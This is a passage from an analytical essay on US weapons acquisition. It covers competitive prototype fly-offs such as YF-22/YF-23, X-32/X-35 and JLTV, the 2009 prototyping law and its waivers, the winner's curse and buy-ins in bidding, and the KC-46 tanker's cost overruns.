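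The YF-23 flew first, in August 1990, and the YF-22 followed in September. Unlike Rider's group in 1974, the Air Force let each team largely decide what to demonstrate. Lockheed fired missiles from the YF-22 and flew it with its nose pointing 60 degrees above the direction of travel. Northrop did neither, so the Air Force had flight data on these points for one aircraft and had to rely on analysis for the other. This weakened the comparison, although each team's choice of what to demonstrate may itself have been informative.

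The Air Force chose the YF-22 in April 1991. Lorell, who relies on press accounts here, reports that the Air Force thought both aircraft were outstanding but considered the YF-22 more balanced and preferred Lockheed's industrial team. The YF-23 was allegedly faster and stealthier, and the YF-22 more maneuverable. The government has kept much of the detailed data secret, so it is hard to tell how much the flights influenced the choice. The Air Force presumably judged the industrial teams more on their proposals and each firm's record than on the flights.

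Some qualities were better tested on the ground than in flight. Lorell describes a 1976 contest in which Lockheed and Northrop each put a model of a stealth aircraft on a pole at a radar range in New Mexico. Lockheed won, and its design led to the F-117. In 1981 the Air Force held a similar contest for a stealth bomber and ran wind-tunnel tests to estimate range. Ben Rich of Lockheed claimed that his firm's design was harder to detect, but Northrop won with a larger aircraft that could fly farther and carry more. Contests like these gave the Air Force measurements of both designs before it had to pay for a flying aircraft of either.

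A single YF-22 would have shown that a stealthy fighter could also be agile and fly supersonically without afterburners, which burn a lot of fuel but which most jets need at such speeds. Comparing it with the YF-23 also showed the Air Force what it gave up by preferring agility. The prototypes did not, however, reveal what the finished aircraft would cost. Lockheed reshaped the wing, tail and nose after the contest, and the first F-22 squadron was not ready until December 2005. Few people doubted how well the F-22 flew, but its price was too high, and the Soviet fighters it was meant to beat had become a much smaller worry. The Air Force ended up with 187 production aircraft instead of the 750 it had once planned to buy.

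### The X-32 against the X-35

The Joint Strike Fighter had to satisfy three services at once. The Air Force wanted an ordinary fighter, the Navy wanted one for its large carriers, and the Marine Corps and the British wanted one that could take off from a short deck and land vertically. Boeing built the X-32 and Lockheed Martin built the X-35.

In *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition*, his testimony to Congress for GAO, Rodrigues (2000) lists what each team's flights had to demonstrate: that one production line could make all three versions, that the aircraft could hover and land vertically, and that it handled well at the low speeds of a carrier approach. Each firm then included the results in a document describing the aircraft it would actually build, and the Pentagon would choose between those documents.

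Vertical landing was the most uncertain part. A hovering aircraft gets no lift from its wings, so its upward thrust has to support its entire weight. Boeing pointed the engine's exhaust downward through nozzles. This was mechanically simple, but the engine had to supply all the lift and could lose power by sucking in its own hot exhaust. Lockheed ran a shaft from the engine to a large fan behind the cockpit, which blew cool air downward. The fan gave much more lift, but it required a clutch and gears and was dead weight for the rest of the flight.

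Both aircraft landed vertically in the summer of 2001. Boeing had to remove parts from the X-32, including the landing-gear doors and a piece of the engine inlet, to make it light enough to do so. On July 20 the X-35 made a short takeoff, flew faster than sound and landed vertically in a single flight, which the X-32 never did.

Tests of the X-35 alone could have shown that its lift fan worked, but the Pentagon needed Boeing's X-32 to find out whether the fan was worth the trouble. If the X-32's simpler method had worked with plenty of thrust to spare, the fan would have looked like a needless complication.

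The comparison was imperfect because Boeing had redesigned its proposed fighter while building the X-32 prototypes. The new version had a separate tail, which the aircraft that pilots tested lacked.

The Pentagon announced on October 26, 2001 that it had chosen Lockheed. The Department of Defense's *Briefing on the Joint Strike Fighter Contract Announcement* (2001) gives few technical reasons. Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that both teams had met or exceeded their performance objectives. James Roche, the secretary of the Air Force, called Lockheed the clear winner on strengths, weaknesses and risks. The evaluation categories included design, logistics, management and past performance. When a reporter asked whether Lockheed had won in every category, Roche preferred to tell the companies first.

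If both aircraft passed, the flights probably mattered mainly as evidence about risk. The Pentagon could tell from them which firm's written promises were based on something it had already seen work.

### What happened to the F-35

At the briefing, Roche estimated that the Air Force's version would cost about $40 million, not counting development, if it were available that day, and that the other two would cost less than $50 million. Lockheed received about $19 billion to develop the aircraft and planned to deliver the first ones in 2008.

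Costs rose quickly. Figures in a document from the Parliament of Australia compare the program in October 2001 with the program in December 2004, after adjusting for inflation:

| | October 2001 | December 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $34.6 billion | $45.0 billion | +30.1% |
| Total program cost | $189.8 billion | $206.3 billion | +8.7% |
| Aircraft | 2,866 | 2,458 | −14.2% |
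| Cost per aircraft, including development | $66.2 million | $83.9 million | +26.7% |

Weight was a large part of the trouble. By 2004 the vertical-landing version was more than 2,000 pounds too heavy. An overweight ordinary fighter needs a longer runway, but one that lands vertically may have to dump fuel or unused weapons before it can land. Lockheed spent many months redesigning the aircraft and removed about 2,700 pounds.

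The X-35 could not have given much warning of this because it lacked internal weapons bays and most of the sensors and other systems that would make the F-35 heavier. Its vertical landing proved that the fan could lift an X-35, but predicting whether the fan could lift a finished F-35 still required an estimate of that aircraft's weight.

By 2012 the estimated cost of the whole program had risen to about $396 billion, from $233 billion in 2001, although the number of planned aircraft had fallen by some 400. Both figures include inflation. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in July 2015, more than three years later than even the 2004 plan had allowed.

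The flights were also a poor guide to how much the three versions would have in common, although demonstrating this was one of their purposes. In 2016 Christopher Bogdan, the general who then ran the program, said the versions shared only 20 to 25 percent of their parts.

Some of this could have been foreseen. Rodrigues noted that in March 1999, before either prototype had flown, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the fighter could cost 47 to 51 percent more per aircraft than the Pentagon expected. The office used different estimating methods, including a different assumption about the cost of stealth. Its estimate gave the Pentagon a better warning about price than roughly a year of flying did.

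The fly-off still gave accurate information about what it tested. F-35s regularly use the lift fan to land on ships. It is harder to judge whether the Pentagon chose the right firm. The F-35's problems do not show that Boeing's X-32 would have done better, because Boeing's fighter would have needed many of the same sensors and much of the same software, and it started with less thrust to spare.

### Why the first contest went better

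The Lightweight Fighter contest looks like the most successful of the three. Scrogham counts 4,535 F-16s and 2,107 aircraft derived from the YF-17. One explanation is that the prototypes were close to the final product and the Air Force had asked for very little.

The Air Force's loose requirement for the Lightweight Fighter left the firms room to innovate. Michael Clarke, the main Air Force test pilot on the YF-17, thought that each firm had introduced six or seven innovations that the Air Force would never have got by specifying them. The loose requirement also made the contest more informative. If the Air Force had told both firms how to control the aircraft, for example, it could not have compared General Dynamics' electronic limits with Northrop's approach of choosing the size of the control surfaces. The Joint Strike Fighter's designers had far less freedom, because each change for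 one service could cause problems for the other two.

The claim about closeness is only partly right. The early F-16 was close to the YF-16, and it was a simple daylight fighter whose performance depended mostly on the airframe and engine, which the Air Force had tested. But the F/A-18 also served successfully for decades, even though it was very different from the YF-17 and the Navy had to pay for a great deal of further development.

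Other differences between the contests may matter as much. The Air Force's planners had picked projects whose technology was already fairly mature. Scrogham gives much of the credit to the testers, who were experienced, got on well and had little interference from their superiors. He works for the test center, and many of his witnesses were recalling the best years of their careers, so his judgment may be too generous. Still, an inexperienced team might easily have let each firm fly only the tests that showed its aircraft at its best. With only three contests to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

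### The parts that a demonstrator leaves out

Critics of fly-offs can argue that the method itself led to the F-35's troubles. A firm can win with an aircraft that flies well but contains almost none of the software, sensors and maintenance equipment that will later cause delays. The firm may even have an incentive to put its best engineers on the demonstration and leave the remaining work until after it wins the contract.

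GAO made a version of this criticism before the choice, using a nine-point scale of technical maturity. At level four, a new radio works as a collection of parts on a laboratory table, and at level seven, something close to the final radio works in a similar aircraft. The program office had named eight areas of technology as critical. Rodrigues reported that none would reach level seven by the planned start of full-scale development, and that six would not reach level six. The prototypes could not help with many of these technologies, such as the integrated avionics, because nobody had planned to put them on board.

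According to GAO, the Pentagon disagreed and said that the risk would be low by March 2001. But it then delayed the start until October. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2001), published a week before the award, found that critical technologies were still not mature enough for a low-risk program.

A good defense of fly-offs is that a demonstrator is useful because it omits parts of the finished aircraft. If each rival had to build a complete set of avionics, the government would pay twice for some of the most expensive parts of the aircraft and wait years longer for a result. It makes more sense to fly the airframe, test the radar in a laboratory or on another aircraft, and assess maintenance separately. The Lightweight Fighter prototypes also lacked a full weapon system, and that contest went well. The F-35's software would have been just as immature in 2001 if the aircraft had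 had no rival.

This reply works only if the buyer does the other tests. In the Joint Strike Fighter program, the contest used some of the money and time meant for them. Both firms ran into design problems and went over budget, so in May 1999 the Pentagon cut the flight tests, dropped some efforts to reduce risk and postponed other demonstrations. Rodrigues also pointed out that a program manager who asks for another year to mature a technology may lose the program's place in the budget. This gives the manager a strong reason to go ahead before the technology is mature.

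Upkeep is the hardest of these things to test early. The Air Force made a modest attempt in 1974, when three sergeants inspected both fighters and suggested changes, down to the type of fastener on the panels. Their inspection could show whether a mechanic could reach a part, but not how long the part would last. Official estimates of the lifetime cost of operating and supporting the American F-35 fleet rose from about $1.1 trillion in 2018 to about $1.6 trillion in 2023.

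The contest also made it harder for Congress to discuss the risks. GAO knew which eight technologies were immature and that replacing one of them with its backup would add weight and cost several billion dollars. But it could not name the technologies in public, because that might have revealed one competitor's plans to the other.

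## The Pentagon's competitive prototyping rules and their results

In September 2007, the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, John Young, made it a general rule that a program could go ahead only if two or more competing teams built prototypes in its early stages. He complained in a memorandum that troubled programs had relied on "paper proposals", Inside Defense reported. Young expected the rule to reduce technical risk, test designs and manufacturing methods, and get weapons into service sooner, according to Nextgov's *Young promises acquisition changes* (2007). Boehm and Lane (2008), in *Using the Incremental Commitment Model (ICM) to Help Execute Competitive Prototyping (CP)*, note that he also wanted prototypes to refine the buyer's requirements.

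Some members of Congress disliked the change. Officials had told lawmakers looking out for Huntsville, a center of missile work, that the military would pick one contractor to develop a new missile called JAGM. A few months later, the lawmakers learned that the military would pay at least two teams and demanded an explanation, Scientific American reported.

Congress wrote the Pentagon's competitive prototyping rule into law in May 2009, in section 203 of the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act. The text, in Wifcon's *Prototyping Requirements for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, required competitive prototypes before Milestone B, the decision to begin full-scale development. If prototyping a whole system was not feasible, the rivals could build critical parts of it. The official in charge could waive the requirement only if the prototypes would cost more than their expected benefits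 over the weapon's life, or if the Pentagon could not meet critical national security objectives without a waiver. Even then, the program had to build a single prototype if that was worth the money.

The official had 30 days to explain a waiver to Congress. If the reason was cost, GAO had 60 days to send Congress a written assessment, but the law gave it no power to overturn the waiver.

### Waivers and repeal

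Fast (2016), in *An Assessment of Early Competitive Prototyping for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, counted about 28 programs that came under the law. Thirteen did some early prototyping, eight got waivers, and seven did neither and went straight into full-scale development. Fast suspects that the managers of those seven thought the rule did not apply. One of the seven was OCX, the GPS ground system that the Space Force gave up on in 2026.

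All eight waivers cited cost. These are the estimates for five of them, in millions of dollars:

| Program | Cost of rival prototypes | Expected benefit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armored troop vehicle (AMPV) | $341 | $0 | 31 months |
| Combat rescue helicopter | $725 | $12 | Unknown |
| F-15 self-protection system | $116 | $7 | 41 months |
| Ground-based air defense (IFPC) | $209 | $10 | 24 months |
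| Presidential helicopter | $3,380 | $542 | 16 months |

The estimated benefits look suspiciously small, and the estimates came from services that were asking to be excused from the rule. GAO accepted that the waivers were consistent with the law but criticized some of the analysis behind them. In the first waiver, for a satellite control system, the Air Force put no dollar value on the benefits, and nobody outside the program office had checked its cost estimate. The Air Force considered only one way of prototyping the rescue helicopter.

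The Navy was more careful with the presidential helicopter, comparing six strategies. GAO's *Department of Defense's Waiver of Competitive Prototyping Requirement* (2013) reports that development would have cost $7.17 billion with one aircraft prototype and $7.71 billion with two competing ones. The Navy expected the same $542 million in savings either way. It therefore put no dollar value on anything it might learn by comparing two aircraft, and under that assumption a second prototype can never be worth buying. The assumption may have been reasonable, since the Navy planned to fit mature equipment into a helicopter already in production.

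The waivers seem to have gone mostly to low-risk programs. In the four programs for which Fast has figures, the cost per unit had risen by at most 1.2 percent by the end of 2015.

Congress repealed section 203 on November 25, 2015, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. Wifcon's *Revision to requirements relating to risk management* records that the House Armed Services Committee still considered competitive prototyping a best practice but thought it did not suit every program. The replacement states only a preference that programs should build competitive prototypes where this is practicable and economical, or single prototypes where it is not. Programs that build none must explain why. GAO no longer has waivers to review. The preference was still in force in 2026, as section 4212 of the U.S. Code's *Major Systems and Major Defense Acquisition Programs Generally*.

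### Do programs with prototypes turn out better?

RAND has studied the use of prototypes several times since the 1950s. In *The Use of Prototypes in Weapon System Development*, Smith, Barbour and colleagues (1981) examined four contests of the 1970s: the Lightweight Fighter, the contest that produced the A-10 attack plane, and two for Army helicopters. They compared the cost, time and forecast accuracy of these programs with those of programs that had skipped the prototype stage.

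In the two Air Force programs, prototypes helped engineers find and fix design flaws early and cheaply. But all four programs had some cost growth after full-scale development began, and there was little sign that the prototypes had improved forecasts much. The tests apparently changed the choice of winner in some cases, though Smith and colleagues thought the runner-up would probably have been nearly as good. They found some evidence that costs grew less on average in prototyped programs, but warned that this might only mean the first estimates were higher and more accurate.

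*The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development* (Drezner, 1992) used a much larger sample, with published information on 287 systems and a survey of 41 program managers. Among about 90 programs with usable cost records, average cost growth, weighted by program size, was 30 percent with prototypes and 16 percent without. First deliveries slipped by an average of 13.7 months with prototypes and 6.2 months without. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

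Prototypes probably did not cause the extra cost growth. Drezner suggests that program managers may have used them mainly on the harder projects. Suppose costs on hard projects grow by 40 percent without prototypes and 30 percent with them, while costs on easy projects grow by 10 percent. If only the hard projects get prototypes, recorded growth will be 30 percent with prototypes and 10 percent without, even though the prototypes helped. A prototype can also reveal a problem, and fixing it can delay the program but improve the weapon.

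Fast's figures point the other way. He measured the change in cost per unit, including development, between the start of full-scale development and the end of 2015. Averaging his figures gives:

| Group | Programs with figures | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototypes | 11 | −5.8% | −21.3% to +3.0% |
| Waiver | 4 | About 0% | −0.7% to +1.2% |
| Neither | 7 | +0.9% | −9.6% to +21.2% |

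The numbers are too weak to support Fast's conclusion that prototyping reduced costs. OCX alone accounts for the average increase in the last group; costs in the other six programs fell by an average of 2.5 percent. The prototyped group includes the F-35, whose costs fell by 5.3 percent, which makes sense only if the baseline was set after that program's large early increases. It also includes a chemical weapons disposal program that tested two machines but held no contest between rival designs.

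Selection bias could also make prototyping look more effective than it was in this sample. A service that can pay two or three teams for several years has money and patience, and its program might have gone well with only one team. Fast treats the fixed-price development contracts that five of the prototyped programs used as a sign of reduced risk. But such contracts also make the firm pay for overruns, so those overruns don't show up in the government's unit cost.

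These studies do not settle whether rival prototypes save money. They provide even less evidence on the value of the second prototype, because they mostly compare programs that built prototypes with programs that did not, rather than programs that built two with programs that built one.

### The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, or JLTV, was meant to replace the Humvee in the Army and Marine Corps. The services wanted it to protect its crew about as well as the M-ATV, a mine-resistant truck, without giving up payload or driving performance. It also had to be light enough for a heavy helicopter to carry in a sling, and a C-130 transport plane had to be able to carry two, according to Defense Industry Daily's *JLTV*. Armor is heavy, so the protection requirement conflicted with the others.

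The services had hoped to invite bids in October 2007. Young refused, citing changing requirements and doubts about the funding and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)* (2009). The program then became one of the first to follow his new policy. In October 2008 three teams won contracts worth $239.8 million in total to design, build and test prototypes. BAE Systems led one, Lockheed Martin led another, and AM General and General Dynamics shared the third.

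All three vehicles had trouble driving in soft soil and fitting the equipment the government supplied. The services wanted an average of at least 2,400 miles between failures serious enough to stop a mission, and all three fell well short. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2011) reports that the services also found that the JLTV could not meet both its protection and its transport goals. They accepted a heavier vehicle and traded away other requirements to reduce its cost.

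GAO had already raised the weight problem in November 2010, when it questioned whether the vehicle could perform as required within the helicopter weight limits. The rival teams' prototypes added evidence about who was at fault. When one team fails, the buyer can blame its engineers, but that explanation is harder to believe when three teams fail.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that a requirement is impossible, and that a good team would fail to meet a possible one 30 percent of the time. After one failure, the chance that the requirement is impossible rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77 percent. After three independent failures, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³), or 97 percent. The 97 percent figure is too high if the teams share suppliers or make the same mistake, but the buyer still learns something when all the rivals fail, and none of them has to accuse the buyer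 of asking for too much.

The contest for the M10 Booker light tank did not lead the Army to correct its requirements in this way, because the builders could make roughly what it had asked for. The JLTV's requirements, by contrast, conflicted physically, and engineers could measure the conflict. The services buying the JLTV also used the first round partly to find out which requirements were achievable before settling on a final design.

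The services created a large gap in the evidence. During the first round, they raised the required protection against explosions under the vehicle to the level of their heavy mine-resistant trucks, but nobody tested the prototypes against the new standard. Some of the extra weight may therefore have come from this change rather than from anything the prototypes revealed. Smith and colleagues had warned in 1981 that prototypes are less useful if the specification changes after the prototype stage for reasons other than the test results.

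In January 2012 the Army invited bids for a second round, open to firms outside the first three teams. Three firms received fixed-price contracts for 22 vehicles each. The eventual winner, Oshkosh, had not led any of the first-round teams, but the first round was still useful to the services. By the end of 2015 the estimated cost per vehicle was 16.2 percent below the baseline. The services had relaxed the transport requirement before setting that baseline, so the drop does not measure what the first round saved.

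### The work of watching two teams

Alliant Techsystems and Lockheed Martin competed for 16 months over JATAS, a Navy missile warning system for aircraft, with ground and flight tests of both prototypes. *Competitive Prototyping* (Overstreet, Bates and Mallicoat, 2013) describes what the program office gained and lost from the contest. Overstreet had managed that office, so this is partly a self-assessment.

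The office saw how well each firm controlled costs and managed its engineers, which a proposal can only describe. The test data made the office more confident in the firms' performance predictions for their final designs. The office's engineers also learned more from watching two approaches than they would have from one. Both firms were reluctant to exceed their planned costs, even though the government was reimbursing them.

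But the office had to hold eight major reviews in 13 months instead of four, without a comparable increase in staff. It also had less influence over the designs. A buyer with a single contractor can ask for an improvement, but the office could not pass one firm's good ideas to the other or change the specification in a way that favored one of them.

This seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, who found that the Air Force ran its 1970s prototype programs with very small staffs and relied on competition to keep the contractors in line. The difference probably lies in what the buyers demanded, since competition can reduce supervision only if the buyer is willing to do less of it. The Air Force's contracts did not require the teams to meet any set level of performance, while the Navy took both JATAS firms through a full series of formal design reviews.

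### Tiltrotors and uncrewed fighters

The Army flew two different aircraft while looking for a successor to its Black Hawk helicopter. Bell's V-280, which first flew in December 2017, had rotors that tilted forward to act as propellers. The Defiant, from Sikorsky and Boeing, followed in March 2019. It had two rotors stacked on one mast and a propeller at the back. The V-280 reached 300 knots, roughly twice the speed of a Black Hawk, so the Army had good evidence that a tiltrotor could fly as fast as it wanted.

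Years of flying had reduced the technical risk, but the Army still decided the contest on the written proposals. It chose Bell in December 2022 after judging Sikorsky's proposal unacceptable for giving too little detail about how the parts of its system would fit together. Sikorsky protested, and GAO upheld the Army's judgment in April 2023.

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside its fighters. In April 2024 the Air Force cut the field from five firms to two, Anduril and General Atomics, before either had flown its aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A at the end of October. The Air Force planned a production decision for fiscal 2026 and kept the option of buying both. Keeping that option protects the Air Force if one design fails, but also gives each firm less reason to point out faults that the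 two aircraft share.

### What a second prototype has to be worth

Smith and colleagues found that a simple prototype stage can cost as little as 1 percent of a program's total acquisition cost, even with two teams. If the buyer needs nearly complete aircraft, as the Army did for the helicopter that became the Black Hawk, the cost can approach 10 percent for each team.

A second prototype pays for itself if

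chance that it prevents a mistake × cost of the mistake ≥ cost of the prototype

The chance should cover only mistakes that one prototype would not have revealed. For a program that costs $10 billion, the smallest mistake that would justify a second prototype is:

| Cost of second prototype | 10% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (0.5% of program) | $500 million | $200 million | $100 million |
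| $300 million (3%) | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| $1 billion (10%) | $10 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |

A cheap rival prototype is easy to justify because mistakes of $500 million are common in programs of this size, but a nearly complete one makes sense only if the buyer is very unsure which design to choose.

The presidential helicopter's second prototype would have cost about $540 million. If it had a 10 percent chance of preventing a mistake, the mistake would have had to be worth $5.4 billion to justify that cost. This is more than the Navy planned to spend on development, so the waiver looks sensible on these numbers. The second and third JLTV teams together cost about $160 million, if the three contracts were of similar size. If they had a 25 percent chance of preventing a mistake, it had to be worth $640 million. The Department of Defense's *JLTV SAR 2021* put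 the expected value of a single follow-on production contract at about $7.3 billion, so the extra teams were probably worth the money.

The buyer also has to decide how thorough the prototypes should be. Boehm and Lane imagine a bold design with an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $20 million, and a safe one that gains $20 million for certain. Choosing the bold design without testing is worth $40 million on average. Perfect information would raise that to $60 million, so no test is worth more than $20 million. A $5 million prototype, which still gives some wrong results, adds $12 million, for a net gain of $7 million. A $15 million prototype gives fewer wrong results but has a net gain of only $1 million.

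The calculation is easy once the buyer knows the chances, but the buyer has to estimate them before testing any prototypes. Drezner looked for firm rules about when to prototype and concluded that none would work, because programs differ too much and nobody can measure their technical risk consistently. He left the decision to experienced managers and engineers.

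## What competing bids reveal about cost, and what they hide

A prototype can show whether a design works, but it is a poor guide to what the finished product will cost. The buyer usually looks first to the firms' bids to estimate that cost, since bids are much cheaper to collect than prototypes.

A buyer can learn about cost from a bid when the firm's price depends on its own private estimate. Suppose a job will cost $100 million. One firm forecasts $93 million and another $112 million, because they talked to different suppliers and planned the work differently. Their average, $102.5 million, is closer to the true cost than either forecast. If the firms' errors are independent, averaging four forecasts halves the typical error.

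Errors in rival firms' cost forecasts are often correlated. If both firms plan to buy the same radar and believe the same optimistic supplier, both forecasts will be too low, and so will their average. A firm may also set its price by guessing what it must offer to win, so its bid depends partly on how it expects its rival to behave.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

A buyer tends to pick a low bid rather than an average one, and the lowest bidder is likely to be the firm that underestimated the cost the most.

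Let the true cost be 100, and let each firm's estimate be equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. Every firm is then right on average. The estimates of n firms divide this 40-point range into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, so the lowest estimate lies about one gap above 80:

average lowest estimate = 80 + 40/(n + 1) = 100 − 20(n − 1)/(n + 1)

For a job that will cost 100, the lowest estimate averages about 93 with two firms, 88 with four, and 84 with nine. If each firm adds 10 to its estimate for profit, the winner of a two-firm contest still earns about 3 on average, but the winner among nine firms loses 6. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it can happen even when no firm has lied and the winner's estimators are as good as anyone else's.

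A careful firm corrects for the winner's tendency to underestimate the cost by asking what winning would imply about its estimate. If it beats three equally competent rivals, its estimate was probably the lowest of four, which is 12 too low on average. So it adds 12 before it adds any profit. Against eight rivals it should add 16, even though it is tempted to cut its price when it faces more competition.

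How much profit a firm can then add depends on the competition. In this example, if the firms know nothing else about the cost and all are careful, each firm's best bid is its estimate plus 20, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, the correction grows and the profit shrinks by the same amount.

| Firms | Average lowest estimate | Correction needed to break even | Winning bid if every firm adds 10 | Winning bid if every firm is careful |
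|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 7 | 103 | 113 |
| 4 | 88 | 12 | 98 | 108 |
| 9 | 84 | 16 | 94 | 104 |

Extra rivals bring the price closer to the true cost when the firms are careful, but push it further below cost when they are careless, leaving the buyer with a contractor that is losing money.

More competition can even raise prices, if caution leads firms facing more rivals to raise their bids by more than the pressure to compete lowers them. Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, tested this with bids for New Jersey state contracts and found that the median cost to the state rose as competition intensified in a large subset of the auctions.

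The buyer sees only the bids, so it has to guess how the firms arrived at them. A bid of 104 could come from a careful firm that estimated the cost at 84 or a careless one that estimated it at 94. If the buyer can work out the estimates, the losing bid becomes useful too. Suppose the two estimates were 84 and 118, and the buyer knows that no firm is ever wrong by more than 20. The low estimate rules out any cost above 104, and the high one rules out any cost below 98. Without the losing bid, the buyer would know only that the cost was between 64 and 104. But to use the bids this way, the buyer needs to know the trade well enough to judge how wrong firms usually are and how much they add to their estimates.

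Sometimes the lowest bid is low for a good reason, for example because the bidder's factory already makes most of the parts. The winner's curse applies only to costs that all the firms would face and must estimate.

### Buying in

In a buy-in, the firm knows that its price is too low. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) describes a firm that bids below its anticipated costs and expects to recover the difference later, either by raising the contract amount after the award, for instance through unnecessary or overpriced changes, or by winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices". A firm that bids below cost and accepts the loss has not bought in under this definition. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501 Buying-in* (2026) requires the contracting officer, who handles the contract for the government, to make sure that the firm does not recover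 its losses from buying in.

A buyer can reduce the winner's curse by giving every bidder better information about the job. This does not prevent a buy-in, because a firm that buys in already knows its price is too low.

Changes made after the contract is awarded are profitable because the buyer no longer has an alternative. Suppose a firm expects a job to cost $100 million and bids $90 million. The buyer later asks for changes that cost the firm $20 million to make, and the firm charges $32 million for them, turning a $10 million loss into a $2 million profit. A bidder that notices a mistake in the specification therefore has a reason not to mention it until it has the contract.

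Road builders typically quote a price per ton for each material. The buyer compares bids using its own estimates of the quantities, but pays for the quantities the builder actually uses. Suppose the buyer expects to need 10,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 tons of gravel. A builder that expects the road to need 15,000 tons of asphalt can add $10 to its asphalt price and take $10 off its gravel price. Its total bid stays the same, but if it is right, it collects an extra $50,000. The bid contains good information about the buyer's mistake, but the buyer has to look at the separate prices to find it.

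Follow-on work usually involves much more money than development. By then the winner of the development contest is typically the only supplier, and it earns more on production than it could on similarly risky work elsewhere, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that advises the Pentagon. IDA doesn't consider this improper.

Firms expect these profits and lower their development bids accordingly. If development will cost 100 and the winner can expect an extra profit of 30 on production, firms may bid as little as 70 for development. The buyer might still pay no more than it should over the whole program. But 70 is a poor estimate of what development costs, and the harder the firms compete, the more of the later profit they subtract from their bids.

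A buyer can block both routes by getting production prices during the original contest and then refusing to change the specification. The US Air Force did much of this when it bought its current tanker, the KC-46.

### The price of the KC-46 tanker

In 2010 the Air Force asked for bids on 179 tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. Boeing's protest had overturned an earlier award to its rivals. This time Boeing proposed a tanker based on its 767 airliner, and EADS, the European parent of Airbus, proposed one based on the larger A330.

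Price was nearly decisive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tanker Answer* explains that both aircraft had to meet 372 mandatory requirements, and that the Air Force would then consider other merits only if the prices were within 1 percent of each other. The prices it compared included 40 years of operating costs, including fuel, and the cost of modifying runways and hangars.

Boeing won in February 2011. Shalal-Esa (2011), in *EADS*, reports the losing firm's figures for both bids:

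| | Boeing | EADS |
|---|---|---|
| Price offered | $21.4 billion | $23.4 billion |
| Price after the Air Force's adjustments | $20.6 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Development alone | $4.4 billion | $3.5 billion |

Boeing asked for more money than EADS did to develop a tanker, so Boeing's advantage must have come from the rest of its offer, which was mostly production. EADS was already building very similar tankers for Australia and other countries. The buyer could therefore learn little from EADS's low development price about what it would cost Boeing to convert a 767.

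Ralph Crosby, the chairman of EADS North America, called Boeing's offer an "extremely lowball bid" meant to keep Airbus from opening a factory in the United States. In *No Protest; EADS Urges Close Boeing Tanker Oversight* (2011), he also urged the government to watch whether Boeing could deliver at that price and on schedule. Crosby was right that the price was low, though a losing bidder could be expected to say so. On April 25, two months after the award, Boeing told the Air Force that it expected development to cost more than the most it could be paid for it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2011). An Air Force spokesman said that no law prevented a firm from bidding below cost.

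Under the fixed-price incentive contract for development, the Air Force and Boeing shared overruns up to a limit. HeraldNet's *McCain calls Boeing’s tanker cost overruns ‘unacceptable’* gives the target cost as $3.9 billion. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Aircraft* (2012) puts the target price, which includes profit, at about $4.4 billion and the ceiling at $4.9 billion. For each dollar above the target cost, the Air Force paid 60 cents and Boeing 40 cents. The price reached the ceiling at a cost of roughly $4.7 billion, and Boeing paid all costs beyond that point.

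| Cost of development | Air Force pays | Boeing's result |
|---|---|---|
| $3.9 billion (target) | $4.4 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| $4.4 billion | $4.7 billion | +$0.3 billion |
| $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion | $0 |
| $5.16 billion (Boeing's estimate by 2012) | $4.9 billion | −$0.26 billion |
| $5.35 billion (government's estimate by 2012) | $4.9 billion | −$0.45 billion |

Senator John McCain objected to what he called a "$600 million subsidy of a low-ball bid", The Hill's *McCain* reports. His figure was 60 percent of a $1 billion overrun, but the ceiling brought the Air Force's share closer to $500 million. Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said the part above the ceiling was "not our problem", according to Breaking Defense's *Boeing’s $300M Tanker Overrun Not Pentagon’s Problem* (2011).

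Boeing said it expected to make money on the program as a whole and that winning could lead to decades of further sales. The Air Force had made it hard for Boeing to recover the loss sooner. The contract set firm prices for the first 19 production aircraft and maximum prices for the other 156. Any change affecting the requirements needed approval from the Air Force's top acquisition official, in consultation with its secretary and chief of staff.

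The losses then grew far beyond what Boeing had expected. Shay Assad, the Pentagon's director of pricing, had told reporters that Boeing estimated its loss at a little under $300 million and that he had no reason to doubt the estimate (Air & Space Forces Magazine). By January 2024 the total for development and production had reached $7 billion, according to a Defense News article republished by Cheddar. In January 2026 Boeing announced another loss of $565 million, bringing the total to more than $8 billion (Defense News, 2026). *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* (Everstine, 2026) puts the total overrun at $9.55 billion. *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (Trevithick, 2026) still used the $8 billion figure in late November. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, had said in July that the risk of further overruns was very low.

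So Boeing apparently accepted the first $300 million loss deliberately but did not foresee the billions that followed. Some of those later losses had little to do with the contest. Boeing blamed the latest one on supply costs and extra support for its factory, which no bidder could easily have forecast in 2011.

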